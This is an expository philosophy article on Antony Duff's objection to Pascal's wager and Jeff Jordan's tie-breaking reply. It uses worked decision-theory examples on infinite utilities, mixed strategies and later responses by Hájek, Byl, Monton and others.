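# Jeff Jordan's reply to Antony Duff on Pascal's wager

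## What was Duff's objection to Pascal's wager?

Pascal's wager is an argument that belief in God is the best bet, whether or not anyone can prove that God exists. It appears in the *Pensées*, a collection of notes by the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal that his editors published in 1670, after his death. Pascal reasoned that belief brings an infinite reward if God exists, so even a small chance of that reward outweighs anything a person could lose by believing.

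In 1986 the British philosopher Antony Duff published a three-page objection, "Pascal's Wager and Infinite Utilities", in the journal *Analysis*. Duff argued that if Pascal's calculation supports belief, it supports every other course of action just as strongly, since any of them might end in belief. The American philosopher Jeff Jordan replied in the same journal in 1991, in "Duff and the Wager". In later work Jordan added a rule for such cases, that one should, all else being equal, do whatever is most likely to bring the reward.

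### Pascal's calculation

The wager is an early piece of decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The theory's main tool is expected utility. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The usual advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

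Duff objected that Pascal's wager is a tie, in which the acts have equal expected utility and decision theory permits either. Alan Hájek's *Pascal's Wager*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates expected utility with a coin game that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. For someone who values money at face value, playing is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5, which beats the 0 for not playing. If the prize were two dollars, playing would also be worth 0, and the two acts would tie.

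The rule Duff used against Pascal was Pascal's own, or very close to it. Pascal wrote that a gambler's uncertain gain should stand to the certain stake in proportion to the chances of winning and losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* derive the rule from that remark. If W is the prize, P the chance of winning it and f the fair price of a ticket, Pascal's proportion is f/(W − f) = P/(1 − P). This simplifies to f = P × W, the expected utility of the ticket.

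The wager fits in a table with two acts and two ways the world might be. The letters a, b and c stand for finite values, and their exact size makes no difference.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | a |
| Wager against God | b | c |

Readers of Pascal disagree about b. Some take it to be hell, with a value of minus infinity. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003), the best-known later treatment of Duff's objection, takes it to be finite, partly because Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect. The choice also affects Duff's argument, because an act with some chance of infinite reward and some chance of infinite loss would have an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Duff's calculation works only if the table has a single infinite entry, as it does here.

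Now let p be the probability that a person gives to God's existence. The two expected utilities are:

- Wagering for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a = ∞
- Wagering against God: p × b + (1 − p) × c = some finite number

The first line depends on some unusual rules of arithmetic, which Oppy (2018) sets out in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*. Adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞. Multiplying ∞ by any positive number, even a small probability, also leaves ∞, while multiplying it by zero gives zero. Multiplying by a small probability doesn't make ∞ finite because the system contains only the ordinary numbers, ∞ and −∞. Half of ∞ cannot be a finite number, since doubling a finite number never yields an infinite one, so it must be ∞. The same reasoning applies to a millionth of ∞.

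The wager therefore applies equally to someone who gives God's existence a probability of 0.9 and someone who gives it a probability of one in a billion, so Pascal does not have to argue with either about the evidence. The only exception is someone who gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero.

Pascal knew that people cannot simply decide to believe. When his imaginary opponent protests that he can't, Pascal tells him to behave like a believer, as earlier converts did, by taking holy water and having masses said, so that the passions that stand in the way weaken. Wagering for God therefore means taking steps meant to bring about lasting belief. Oppy doubts that this is enough for the infinite reward, because one cannot just choose to believe and, on Pascal's theology, it is unclear that anything short of belief secures the reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests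 that a follower of Pascal might answer that God would fully reward a sincere attempt. But if the reward requires belief, going to Mass gives a person only a chance of it, since the person must come to believe and God must exist. One can then ask how likely other courses of action are to lead to belief.

### Duff's argument

Hájek quotes the central passage of Duff's paper. It begins from the observation that nothing a person does can make it absolutely certain that he will not come to believe in God. Duff infers that "every course of action has an infinite expected value". He gets that value by multiplying three things: the infinite value of believing in God, the probability that God exists, and the probability that he will come to believe. Written out for any course of action, the sum is:

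expected utility = ∞ × (probability that God exists) × (probability that this course ends in belief) + a finite amount

If neither probability is zero, the total is infinite however small the second probability is, by the same rule that let Pascal ignore the size of the first. Duff concludes that he has no reason to try to make his own belief more likely, since "no such increase in probability can increase the expected value of my actions" (quoted in Jackson and Rogers, *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, 2019).

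For example, suppose a woman gives God's existence a probability of 0.1. She thinks that starting to attend Mass would give her a 0.5 chance of coming to a lasting belief, and that staying away would give her a 0.001 chance, since people occasionally convert without planning to. Suppose also that only believers are saved, and that her chance of coming to believe is the same whether or not God exists.

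| | Chance of lasting belief | Chance of salvation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend Mass | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | ∞ |
| Stay away | 0.001 | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 | ∞ |

Mass makes her salvation 500 times as likely. If salvation were worth a million units, that difference would show up in the totals: the chance of salvation would contribute 50,000 units to the value of attending and 100 to the value of staying away. Because salvation is worth ∞, both contributions are ∞ and the factor of 500 vanishes. (The assumption that her conversion is independent of God's existence is only for convenience. Perhaps God helps people to believe, but as Hájek notes of the original wager, the sums come out the same as long as the relevant probability is positive.)

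The tie also gives her no reason to stay away from church. Free Sunday mornings have only finite value, and adding a finite amount to ∞ leaves it unchanged. Duff's argument therefore doesn't show that the unbelieving life is the better bet. On his reckoning, both lives have the same infinite expected value, as does anything else she might do with her time.

The argument depends on the 0.001 being more than zero. If she were completely certain that staying away would never lead her to belief, the chance of salvation in the second row would be zero, the expected utility of staying away would be finite, and Pascal's argument would succeed. Hájek, who accepts nearly everything in Duff's version, adds a caveat here. The probabilities in the calculation are those of a particular person, and Duff's observation doesn't guarantee that every person will assign a positive one. Hájek went on to look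 for an argument that would cover all rational people. The caveat seems to matter little for most actual people, because someone who thought it impossible that she would change her mind about religion in the forty or fifty years she has left would be claiming to know a good deal about her future self.

### A coin toss and an ordinary life

Hájek starts from another way to reach the tie. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin, then wagers for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails. Half the time the person takes an act worth ∞, and half the time an act worth something finite, so the whole plan is worth ½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number) = ∞. Decision theorists call a plan that leaves the choice between acts to chance a "mixed strategy". A die or a lottery ticket would work as well as a coin.

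In the passage about what no course of action can make certain, Duff argues from the chance that someone living an ordinary life will come to believe in God. His unbeliever goes about his business, with some small probability of conversion, rather than letting a coin decide. Jackson and Rogers give the example of tying one's shoe, which has infinite expected utility because there is some chance that a person who does so will eventually come to believe in God. They present the coin and the shoe as one "mixed strategies objection" and credit it to both Duff and Hájek, and Oppy also cites both men for it. But the two versions rest on different assumptions, and a reply to one may not answer the other.

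The coin version of the objection keeps all of Pascal's table, including the finite value of wagering against God, and only adds a third act that Pascal left out, the coin toss. It does not depend on how often unbelievers convert. The third act is its weak point, because Pascal insisted that everyone must wager one way or the other, and a defender of Pascal could say that a person waiting for a coin to land has so far wagered against God.

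That reply does not answer the ordinary-life version, because the acts in that version are Pascal's own. The woman in the example either takes the steps toward belief or does not, but the value of not taking them changes. The finite entries in the second row of the table are right only if a person who wagers against God today never comes to believe, and she might be attending Mass in ten years. Hájek presumes that Pascal would count such a latecomer among the saved, provided the belief lasted until death. The ordinary-life version therefore applies more widely. Unlike the coin version, it needs a premise about the chance of conversion, but with that premise it needs no special device, and every act that leaves a person some chance of believing has the same expected value.

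### What Duff took the argument to show

Duff cautiously wrote that the result "might look like a *reductio ad absurdum* of the Wager", a demonstration that Pascal's assumptions lead to an absurd conclusion. He added that it might more particularly suggest that "there is something wrong with trying to capture infinity with probability".

If the problem is specific to the wager, Pascal's argument fails but decision theory is unaffected. If it comes from multiplying infinite values by probabilities, it will arise wherever someone assigns an infinite value to an outcome, religious or not. The second explanation seems closer to the truth, at least as far as the arithmetic goes, since any infinite prize other than salvation would produce the same two rows in the Mass example. Hájek disagrees with Duff here and thinks decision theory can handle infinite values if it represents them more carefully.

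The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already run into the problem in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, in a passage that Hájek reproduces. Jeffrey imagined an agent who thinks that one act gives a .99 chance of heaven and another a .01 chance, and that all other consequences are finite. He thought it clear that such an agent "would and should strongly prefer" the first act. But standard theory ranks the two acts equally, because .99 × ∞ = .01 × ∞ = ∞.

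Jeffrey's case has the same structure as the Mass example, with a ratio of 99 in place of 500. Duff added the observation that an unbeliever who ignores Pascal is already in the position of someone holding the .01 ticket. But Jeffrey's verdict creates a problem for Duff's conclusion that he had no reason to raise his chance of believing. If Jeffrey is right that the agent *should* prefer the better chance of heaven, then the woman in the Mass example, granted her other assumptions, has a strong reason to go to Mass that isn't reflected in her expected utilities. Anyone who defends Pascal against Duff has to say what that reason is.

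## How did Jordan answer Duff, and does the answer work?

Jordan answers that the better chance of the reward is itself the reason to choose one act over another. After the 1991 paper, he returned to the problem in *Pascal's Wager and the Problem of Infinite Utilities* (1993) and in the fourth chapter of his book *Pascal's Wager: Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* (2006). In this later work he added principle N, the rule that if every available act has infinite expected utility and all else is equal, one should do the act most likely to bring the reward.

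### How the rule breaks the tie

In the Mass example, attending gives the woman a 0.05 chance of salvation and staying away gives her a 0.0001 chance. Both acts have infinite expected utility, so under principle N she should choose the one with the higher chance of salvation, which is going to Mass.

The rule also covers the coin toss. Suppose she attends Mass if a coin lands heads and stays away if it lands tails. Her chance of coming to believe is then halfway between 0.5 and 0.001, or 0.2505, and her chance of salvation is a tenth of that.

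| | Expected utility | Chance of salvation | Rank under principle N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend Mass | ∞ | 0.05 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | ∞ | 0.02505 | 2 |
| Stay away | ∞ | 0.0001 | 3 |

A strategy that used a die or a lottery ticket would fall elsewhere between the top and bottom rows. No mixed strategy can beat simply going to Mass, because an average of two unequal chances is smaller than the larger one.

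As worded, principle N doesn't apply to the pure coin version of the objection, because not every available act has infinite expected utility. Wagering against God keeps the finite value it has in Pascal's table. One can easily fix this by first dropping the acts with finite expected utility, as Pascal would, and then choosing by probability among the rest.

Jordan's rule does not change Duff's arithmetic. All three acts still have an expected utility of ∞, so the rule to maximise expected utility still cannot separate them. Principle N is therefore a new premise, and in the ordinary-life version of the objection the whole argument depends on it. If every act has infinite expected utility, maximising rules none of them out, and the wager becomes advice to do whatever is most likely to get you to heaven. That may be good advice, but it no longer rests on a calculation of expected utility.

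The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed much the same rule in an essay for *Gambling on God* (1994), a collection that Jordan edited. He wrote that when expectations are infinite, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its ...". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this line and notes that the principle is not in Pascal's text, but that a Pascalian might welcome it as a "friendly addition". Schlesinger used it against both Duff and the many-gods objection, which is that gods other than Pascal's might also offer infinite rewards. According to Golding's (1996) review of the collection, Jordan had already responded to the many-gods objection in another 1991 paper, arguing that one should pick the most probable god even though the expected utilities tie.

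Golding was not persuaded. He thought that if multiplying by ∞ gives the same result for a large chance and a tiny one, we have some reason to distrust the method even for Pascal's original comparison, between an infinite prize and a finite one. Roy Sorensen, another contributor to the collection, argued that decision theory itself must find room for infinite value, though by Golding's account he wasn't sure how. If Sorensen is right, a tie-breaking rule doesn't go far enough, because it keeps a theory on which a better chance of heaven is worth no more than a worse one.

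Choosing by probability also has a price, which is that the odds on God's existence start to matter again. Under principle N, the verdict depends on whether some other course offers a better chance of an infinite reward. Craig Duncan (2008), who reviewed Jordan's book in *Mind* and found the rule plausible, imagined a god who saves religious sceptics and turns believers away. Let s be the probability that the woman gives to this god, alongside her 0.1 for Pascal's. Her total chances of salvation are:

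- Attend Mass: 0.05 + 0.5s, since half the time she remains a sceptic
- Stay away: 0.0001 + 0.999s, since she almost certainly remains one

Mass is the better choice only if s is below 0.1, which makes Pascal's God the more probable of the two. Duncan finds the sceptics' god and the traditional Christian God about equally improbable. On his estimates, the two acts would tie in probability as well, and principle N would not settle which to choose.

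Jordan replies by giving invented gods a probability of exactly zero, arguing that bare logical possibility is not evidence. It is logically possible that he had no parents, for example, but he thinks it reasonable to be certain that he did. Duncan is tempted to agree in general but thinks there is a case for a god who gave people reason and approves of their using it. Either way, the reply doesn't work against Duff, because people do convert unexpectedly, and that is evidence for the woman's 0.001 chance of converting.

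### Monotonicity

Principle N closely resembles monotonicity, an axiom in the standard version of decision theory that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa set out in *Games and Decisions* (1957), so it looks less like a rule made up to rescue Pascal. Monotonicity requires that, of two gambles on the same two prizes, one prefer the gamble with the higher chance of the better prize. For example, if two lotteries both pay either £100 or £20, one should prefer the lottery more likely to pay £100.

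Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, used the monotonicity axiom to show that infinite utility fits badly into the standard theory, a point he credited to Edward McClennen. Suppose the better prize is worth ∞ and the other is worth some finite amount. One gamble offers the better prize with probability p, and a second gamble offers it with a smaller, nonzero probability q. Monotonicity requires a preference for the first gamble. But both have an expected utility of ∞, and on Jordan's account the rule to maximise expected utility requires indifference between gambles with equal expected utility. Nobody can do both, so a person who admits infinite utilities has to break either the axiom or the rule.

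Principle N follows monotonicity whenever acts tie at infinite expected utility. Whether this breaks the rule of maximising expected utility depends on what maximising involves. If it means only that one should never choose an act when another has higher expected utility, a tie leaves the choice open and one can use principle N to decide. If expected utility is supposed to measure how good an act is, as Jordan assumed in 1998, tied acts are equally good and principle N contradicts the theory. A defender of the 1993 reply can take the first view, but must then accept that one of two acts with the same expected utility can still be clearly better.

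Infinite utility also violates a second axiom, continuity. Kevin Grumball (2013), in his thesis *Pascal's Wager*, explains the axiom with prizes of £20, £50 and £100. A gamble between £100 and £20 is worse than a sure £50 if the probability of £100 is tiny and better if it is close to 1, so the two are equally attractive at some probability in between (0.375, if one values money at face value). If the top prize has infinite utility, there is no such probability, because any positive chance of the prize beats the sure £50. Principle N doesn't solve this problem, because it ranks chances of an infinite prize against one another, and the problem comes from comparing those chances with finite goods.

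### When is all else equal?

Monotonicity supports principle N only where the two gambles have the same two prizes. In the wager they usually don't, because going to Mass takes up Sunday mornings and a serious religious life may require much greater sacrifices. Pascal's imaginary opponent worries that he "may perhaps wager too much", and Pascal, in reply, calls the stake finite.

One could read "all else equal" strictly, so that any difference in finite goods makes the acts unequal. Principle N then doesn't apply to the woman's choice, because staying away has something in its favour. Duff's tie would remain in the case Pascal cared about, where an unbeliever would have to give something up.

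Or one could say that finite differences don't count, since adding a finite amount to ∞ leaves ∞. Under Principle N, she must then go to Mass, but she may have to do much more. Suppose that entering a convent would raise her chance of lasting belief from 0.5 to 0.500001, and so her chance of salvation by one in ten million. She would have to leave her family and work, as long as their value was finite. If moving to a stricter convent would add another one in ten million but meant giving up her remaining comforts, she would have to move.

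Pascal might not have minded, since he wrote that where there is an infinity to gain, "you must give all". Jeffrey's example of the .99 and .01 chances of heaven also favours the looser reading, because he stipulated only that the other consequences were finite, not that they were equal. But the gap between those two probabilities is so wide that hardly anyone would hesitate. It's much less obvious that a person should give up everything she has for one chance in ten million. Jordan's rule supports Pascal only on the looser reading, and that reading has little intuitive appeal when the gain in probability is small.

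A Pascalian could try to avoid the problem by denying that belief requires any sacrifice. Pascal ends his discussion by promising that the wagerer will "gain in this life", in honesty, gratitude and friendship. Jordan's 2006 book cites social-science studies that purport to show that believers are on average happier and healthier than non-believers. If churchgoing improves both the woman's earthly life and her chance of heaven, she sacrifices nothing and either reading of the phrase works, though the strict one may need a small amendment. But Duncan notes that prominent scientists have challenged this research. Even if the research is correct, an average over all believers is weak evidence about what religion would do for someone who has to leave a marriage or a career to practise it.

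Schlesinger's second reply to Duff leads back to the same difficulty. He suggested that God may reserve further good qualities of the afterlife for those who sought belief, rather than those who stumbled into it. Golding answered that if finite extras in heaven count, finite losses on earth must count too. This brings back the opponent's worry about wagering too much, which Pascal had introduced the infinite reward to answer.

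### Byl's two eternities

John Byl, in "On Pascal's Wager and Infinite Utilities" (1994), found a different gap in Jordan's rule. Suppose two courses of action each offer a 0.05 chance of everlasting life, but each day of the life offered by the second is twice as happy. Both have infinite expected utility and the same chance of success, so principle N gives no reason to choose the second. But the second is surely better, just as a wage of £2 a day for ever is better than one of £1 a day.

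Byl's alternative, as Grumball explains it, is to put off infinity until the end of the calculation. Let heaven be H units of happiness a day for T days. While T is finite, so are the expected utilities, and one can divide one act's by the other's. Then one lets T grow without limit and sees where the ratio settles. For the coin toss against wagering outright, with p as the probability that God exists, the ratio is:

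(½ × p × H × T) / (p × H × T) = ½

So the coin toss is worth half as much. The ratio between the two eternities is 2, because H is twice as large in one as in the other.

The method also works when an action has finite drawbacks. In the Mass example, suppose each day in heaven is worth 1 unit and staying away from church is worth an extra 1,000 units over the woman's earthly life.

| Days in heaven | Attend Mass | Stay away | Ratio |
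|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,001 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 1,100 | 45 |
| 1 billion | 50,000,000 | 101,000 | 495 |

If heaven lasted 10,000 days, about 27 years, she would do better to stay at home. As the number of days increases, the 1,000 units matter less and the ratio approaches 500, the factor that disappeared when both totals were infinite.

This improves on principle N by showing how much better one act is than another and by taking account of the quality of the reward as well as its probability. It also justifies ignoring finite losses, since a long enough heaven outweighs any of them. But the verdict about the convent stays the same, because an extra chance of one in ten million makes up for a loss of 1,000 units after the first ten billion days of an eternal heaven.

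Byl's method works only if time passes in heaven, because it depends on increasing T. In his 1998 paper, Jordan points out, crediting William Lycan, that an infinite utility of this kind requires an everlasting afterlife, one that goes on through time, whereas some theists think of eternity as timeless.

### Jordan's turn to finite utilities

In the same 1998 paper, Jordan advised Pascalians to give up infinite utility, mainly because it clashes with the axioms of the standard theory. He argued that people trust the rule to maximise expected utility because it follows from those axioms, so a Pascalian who rejects one has to defend the rule in some other way. The obvious defence, the law of large numbers, is unavailable because a person wagers on God only once, and average winnings tend toward the expected value only over many repetitions of a bet.

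He also saw that infinite utilities would affect decisions outside religion. If there is even a remote chance that opening an umbrella leads to an infinite loss, and a remote chance that being caught in the rain without one does, both acts have an expected utility of −∞. They tie for the same reason that Duff's acts do. A counterpart of principle N could break the tie in favour of whichever act was less likely to lead to the infinite loss, but then getting wet would have no bearing on the decision.

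Finite utilities remove both problems. If salvation is worth a million units, the woman should attend Mass unless the drawbacks of churchgoing exceed 49,900 units. The calculation includes those drawbacks, so nobody has to decide what "all else equal" covers. Duff's objection no longer applies because it depended on multiplying by ∞. Jordan compared the result to the case for acting on global warming before the evidence is conclusive, where a very large possible loss outweighs considerable doubt. He briefly considered number systems with more manageable infinities, but thought that a practical argument shouldn't need mathematics that ordinary people could not use.

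The finite wager reaches fewer people. Jordan sorted its possible readers by the probability they give to God's existence. Those who put it above one half already believe and don't need the argument, and those who put it at exactly zero are out of reach of either version. For the others the two versions compare as follows:

| Reader | Infinite wager | Finite wager |
|---|---|---|
| Gives God a probability of one half | Applies | Applies |
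| Gives no definite probability | Applies | Applies |
| Gives a probability above zero but below one half | Applies | Applies to some |

Jordan thought the finite wager could persuade the upper third of the last group and some of the middle third, but "no doubt" could not persuade the bottom third.

That estimate looks too pessimistic, at least if he meant thirds of the range between zero and one half. The bottom third would then be everyone below about 0.17, including the woman in the Mass example, and a reward of a million units gives her ample reason to go. Even if churchgoing meant giving up 1,000 units, the argument would still work at a probability of about one in 500. The probability below which the argument fails depends on the size of the finite reward, as Jordan noted when he wrote that a greater utility allows a lower probability. But any fixed finite reward and any real sacrifice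 will produce such a cut-off, and someone who puts God's existence at one in a billion may well fall below it, whereas Pascal's original argument applied to that person as much as to anyone else.

Jordan kept principle N after 1998 and used it in his 2006 book to defend Pascal's version of the wager. By then, however, he preferred a wager that relies on the benefits of belief in this life, modelled on William James's essay "The Will to Believe".

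## Does Jordan's reply survive Hájek's argument that the wager is invalid?

Jordan's reply survives as a new argument for wagering for God, but it doesn't rescue Pascal's own argument. Hájek argued in 2003 that Pascal's argument is invalid, meaning that its conclusion could be false even if its premises were true. Most earlier critics had attacked the premises, and several, including J. L. Mackie, Nicholas Rescher and Ian Hacking, had explicitly conceded that the argument was valid.

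### Three premises and a coin

Hájek gives the wager three premises:

1. Rationality requires a person to give God's existence a positive probability.
2. The table of outcomes is Pascal's, with an infinite value for wagering for God if God exists and finite values everywhere else.
3. Rationality requires a person to do the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

The conclusion is that rationality requires a person to wager for God. Hájek grants all three premises and uses the coin toss to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. The third premise requires a person to perform the act with the highest expected utility "when there is one". Tossing the coin has the same infinite expected utility as wagering outright, so no single act has the highest and the premise doesn't apply. Someone who tosses the coin therefore breaks no rule that Pascal relied on. The same is true however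 small the chance of wagering for God, as long as it is above zero. Hájek's most extravagant substitute for the coin is a meteor that passes through a mountain by quantum tunnelling.

Hájek then extends the point, as Duff had, to everything a person might do. Even someone who worships the devil to avoid believing in God should allow some chance that the effort will fail. Every act would then have infinite expected utility, which would make practical reasoning useless. Since it is plainly not useless, Hájek concludes that decision theory cannot use infinite utilities in this naive form.

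Duff considered only his own chances of conversion. To cover every rational person, Hájek adds regularity, the requirement that a rational person give probability zero only to contradictions. One argument for regularity is that, on the usual rules for learning from evidence, someone who starts at probability zero stays there whatever she later finds out. Another is Abner Shimony's 1970 proof, which Hájek cites, that a person who violates regularity will accept bets on which she cannot gain and might lose. For example, an unbeliever who gives probability zero to her own conversion should be willing to promise, for nothing in return, to pay £100 if she ever converts.

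Regularity also supports Pascal's first premise, which he had not argued for. If God's existence is not a contradiction, a rational person must give it a positive probability. But it is also not a contradiction for someone to ignore the wager, go for a beer and convert later, so a rational person must give that a positive probability too. A Pascalian who uses regularity to make the wager apply to firm atheists therefore also gives going for a beer infinite expected utility.

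### An invalid argument or a false premise?

One could say instead that the second premise is false, because Pascal's table leaves out the coin toss. Hájek answers in a note that decision theorists normally list only the pure acts and treat the mixtures as available automatically, with expected utilities that follow from the entries. Nobody could list every mixture anyway, because there are uncountably many, too many for even an endless list. On this view the table is complete and the inference is invalid. He adds that it may not matter much whether we call the argument invalid or say it has a false premise, since it is unsound either way.

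This defence works for the coin, but it is less convincing for the woman who stays away from Mass and might convert in ten years. If a late convert receives the infinite reward, as Hájek presumes, then wagering against God today does not have the finite value that Pascal's table gives it, and the second premise is false. Hájek counts the possibility that a believer might permanently lose her faith as an objection to the table, and it seems consistent to treat a late conversion in the same way.

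The coin version shows that the argument is invalid, while Duff's ordinary-life version arguably shows that it has a false premise. Jordan's principle N fits the second diagnosis better, because it starts from a corrected table in which the unbeliever's row is also infinite.

### Does a tie-breaking rule save Pascal?

Hájek discusses Schlesinger's version of the rule and finds it plausible at first sight. He agrees that it rules out the coin, the die and every other mixed strategy, and says that Pascal might have done well to adopt it. But Pascal didn't adopt it, so a valid argument that uses the rule does not show that Pascal's own argument is valid.

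Hájek does not discuss principle N. His reference list includes *Gambling on God* and Jordan's 1998 paper, but not the 1991 reply to Duff or the 1993 paper. His answer still applies to principle N, because that principle also adds to Pascal's three premises.

Another objection to Schlesinger's rule applies less easily to Jordan's reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sorensen objected that the rule was ad hoc. One way to put this is that the rule lacks the foundations that support maximising expected utility. Jordan can partly answer this with the monotonicity axiom, which is one of those foundations but covers only gambles on the same two prizes.

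If a Pascalian counts monotonicity as part of the third premise, because it is an axiom of the standard theory, then the wager's premises contradict one another on Jordan's own 1998 account. On that account, the axiom conflicts with the rule to maximise expected utility once a prize is infinite. Contradictory premises can never all be true, so there is no situation in which they are all true and the conclusion is false. This makes the argument trivially valid, but it also means the argument can never be sound.

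It is better to state the addition openly. For the woman in the Mass example, the repaired argument runs:

1. Every act open to her has infinite expected utility.
2. Going to Mass gives her the best chance of the infinite reward.
3. All else is equal.
4. If every available act has infinite expected utility and all else is equal, she should do the act most likely to bring the reward (principle N).
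5. Therefore, she should go to Mass.

This argument is valid, so Hájek's charge does not apply to it, but it may not be sound. The second premise fails if some other god offers her a better chance of an infinite reward for staying away, and the third is doubtful whenever religion requires her to give something up. Golding had proposed a rule in 1994 that avoids the third premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes it, one should take the best chance of an infinite value "regardless of what other probabilities or finite values are at stake". This simplifies the argument, but it also obliges her to enter a convent if doing so raises her chance of an infinite reward by one in ten million.

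The fourth premise is better supported. Jackson and Rogers imagine two heavens that are equally happy at every moment and last for ever. One offers a 0.000001 chance of entry and the other a 0.999999 chance, with annihilation for those who don't get in. Anyone should prefer the second, and Jackson and Rogers conclude that the mixed-strategies objection exposes a structural problem in the wager but not a substantive one. The example is convincing, but it varies only the probabilities, so it supports the fourth premise and not the third.

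Hájek could accept most of this. In *Blaise and Bayes* (2012) he proposed new rules of his own for comparing acts of infinite expected utility, and in 2003 he had already offered valid reformulations of the wager that need no tie-breaker. So he and Jordan disagree less than the word "invalid" suggests. Jordan asked whether an unbeliever still has a good reason to seek belief, while Hájek asked whether Pascal's premises establish that she must.

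### Could an unbeliever rule out conversion?

One could also resist the tie by denying that every act has some chance of leading to belief. Five years before Hájek used regularity against Pascal, Jordan had rejected it in *Pascal's wager revisited* so that he could give invented theologies a probability of zero.

Jordan accepted that this would expose a person to a series of bets on which she always loses, but he thought that only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit her. He seems to have overstated the problem. On Hájek's description of Shimony's result, she can never gain from the bets but loses only in some circumstances. A woman who promises to pay £100 if she turns out to have had no parents has accepted such a bet, and she has little to worry about.

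The case for rejecting regularity is reasonably strong, but it doesn't help against Duff. Jordan reserves zero for possibilities with no credible evidence behind them, and conversion is an ordinary event. Hájek doesn't need regularity either, and calls his use of it "overkill". His argument needs only a positive probability of conversion, whatever the reason for it. Rejecting regularity doesn't affect the coin toss, since everyone gives a fair coin some chance of landing heads. Pascal would also lose the easy defence of his first premise. A Pascalian who followed Jordan would have to give the firm atheist some evidence for God, which the infinite reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

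### Rolling the die again

Twenty years after Jordan's reply to Duff, Bradley Monton returned to the problem in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (*Analysis*, 2011). Monton imagines an unbeliever who rolls a die and will believe in God only if it lands on one. If it lands on another number, she is still an unbeliever and faces the same choice again. Monton argues that if it was rational to roll the first time, she should keep rolling until she gets a one.

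With a six-sided die, she has an 84 per cent chance of believing within ten rolls and a 99.99 per cent chance within fifty. A die with more sides takes longer, but as long as the number of sides is finite and fixed, the probability of eventually rolling a one is 1. Monton thinks she should skip the rolling and believe at once, because she can see that the rolling will end in belief.

Monton's argument appears to have a gap, because a tie permits her to roll but does not require it. But on Pascal's table, giving up after a losing roll has a finite value, while rolling again and believing outright both have an infinite one, so she may do either of those but may not give up. To that extent Monton's argument holds against the pure coin version.

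Hájek anticipated something like it in note 13 of his paper (Monton cites it as note 11). There he asks whether a losing toss puts a person back where she started, so that she might as well have wagered outright. He first replies that a good strategy need not have the best result, just as fire insurance is sensible even if the house never burns down. He then says that the losing toss does not change her expectation, which remains infinite "whatever you do next".

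Monton calls this a mistake and compares a mixed strategy to a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $500. The ticket is worth $50 before the draw and nothing once it has lost. He argues that the expected utility of following a mixed strategy likewise changes when the die lands on the wrong side.

Jordan is right that the losing ticket is worthless, but Hájek's claim was about whatever the woman in the Mass example does next. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide whether to attend, and it comes up against going. She still has a 0.001 chance of coming to believe, and so a 0.0001 chance of salvation, which gives her next act infinite expected utility.

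Hájek's answer has its own weakness, however. He attached the note to a sentence claiming that the coin toss alone shows that Pascal's argument is invalid. If a person who lost the toss had no chance of later belief, her expectation would become finite, as Monton says. Hájek's defense of the coin-toss version therefore relies on the chance of later belief, which comes from the ordinary-life version.

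Monton concedes that his argument does not answer the ordinary-life version. If belief is not a matter of will, a person can only try to believe, and someone who doesn't try may come to believe anyway. Monton writes that nothing in his paper gives people who cannot believe at will "any incentive to try to believe". His argument therefore does not apply to the reader Pascal had in mind, whom Pascal sent to take holy water because he could not believe at will.

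His other concession is about delay. An unbeliever who can believe at will might decide to do so in fifty years' time. This plan has infinite expected utility if she has any chance of living that long, and it involves no losing roll after which she would reconsider. Suppose she is thirty, gives God's existence a probability of 0.1 and thinks she has a 0.6 chance of reaching eighty. Waiting gives her at most a 0.06 chance of salvation, while believing now gives her a 0.1 chance if the belief lasts. Both plans have infinite expected utility, but principle N favours believing now.

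### Dice with more and more sides

In 2012, Robertson replied to Monton by pointing out that repeated gambles need not end in belief if the chance of winning shrinks fast enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For example, an unbeliever could toss two coins and believe if both land heads. If she loses, she could toss three coins, then four, and so on, each time believing only if all of them land heads. Her chances of winning each round are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which are all positive, so every round has infinite expected utility.

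| Rounds played | Chance of belief by then, six-sided die | Chance of belief by then, one more coin each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 31% | 34% |
| 5 | 60% | 41% |
| 10 | 84% | 42% |
| 50 | 99.99% | 42% |

Even if she continues with the coins forever, she has about a 58 per cent chance of never believing. Robertson's own example uses dice with 4 sides, then 9, then 16, and so on through the square numbers. The chance of losing every roll is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, and the running product goes 3/4, 2/3, 5/8, 3/5, approaching one half.

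Kenny Easwaran and Monton answered in the same year. Time is continuous, they argued, so an idealised roller could complete Robertson's whole endless sequence in an instant or two and would then have to decide what to do next. By Monton's reasoning, she should roll again. They proved that if she uses mixed strategies at uncountably many times, each with some chance of leading her to wager for God, she will do so at one of those times with probability 1. (They assume that nobody who wagers for God goes back on it.)

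The proof blocks Robertson's method because chances that shrink towards zero must be countable. If there are uncountably many positive chances, infinitely many of them must be larger than some fixed amount, perhaps one in a billion. Those rolls alone make a win certain in the long run, as with an ordinary die.

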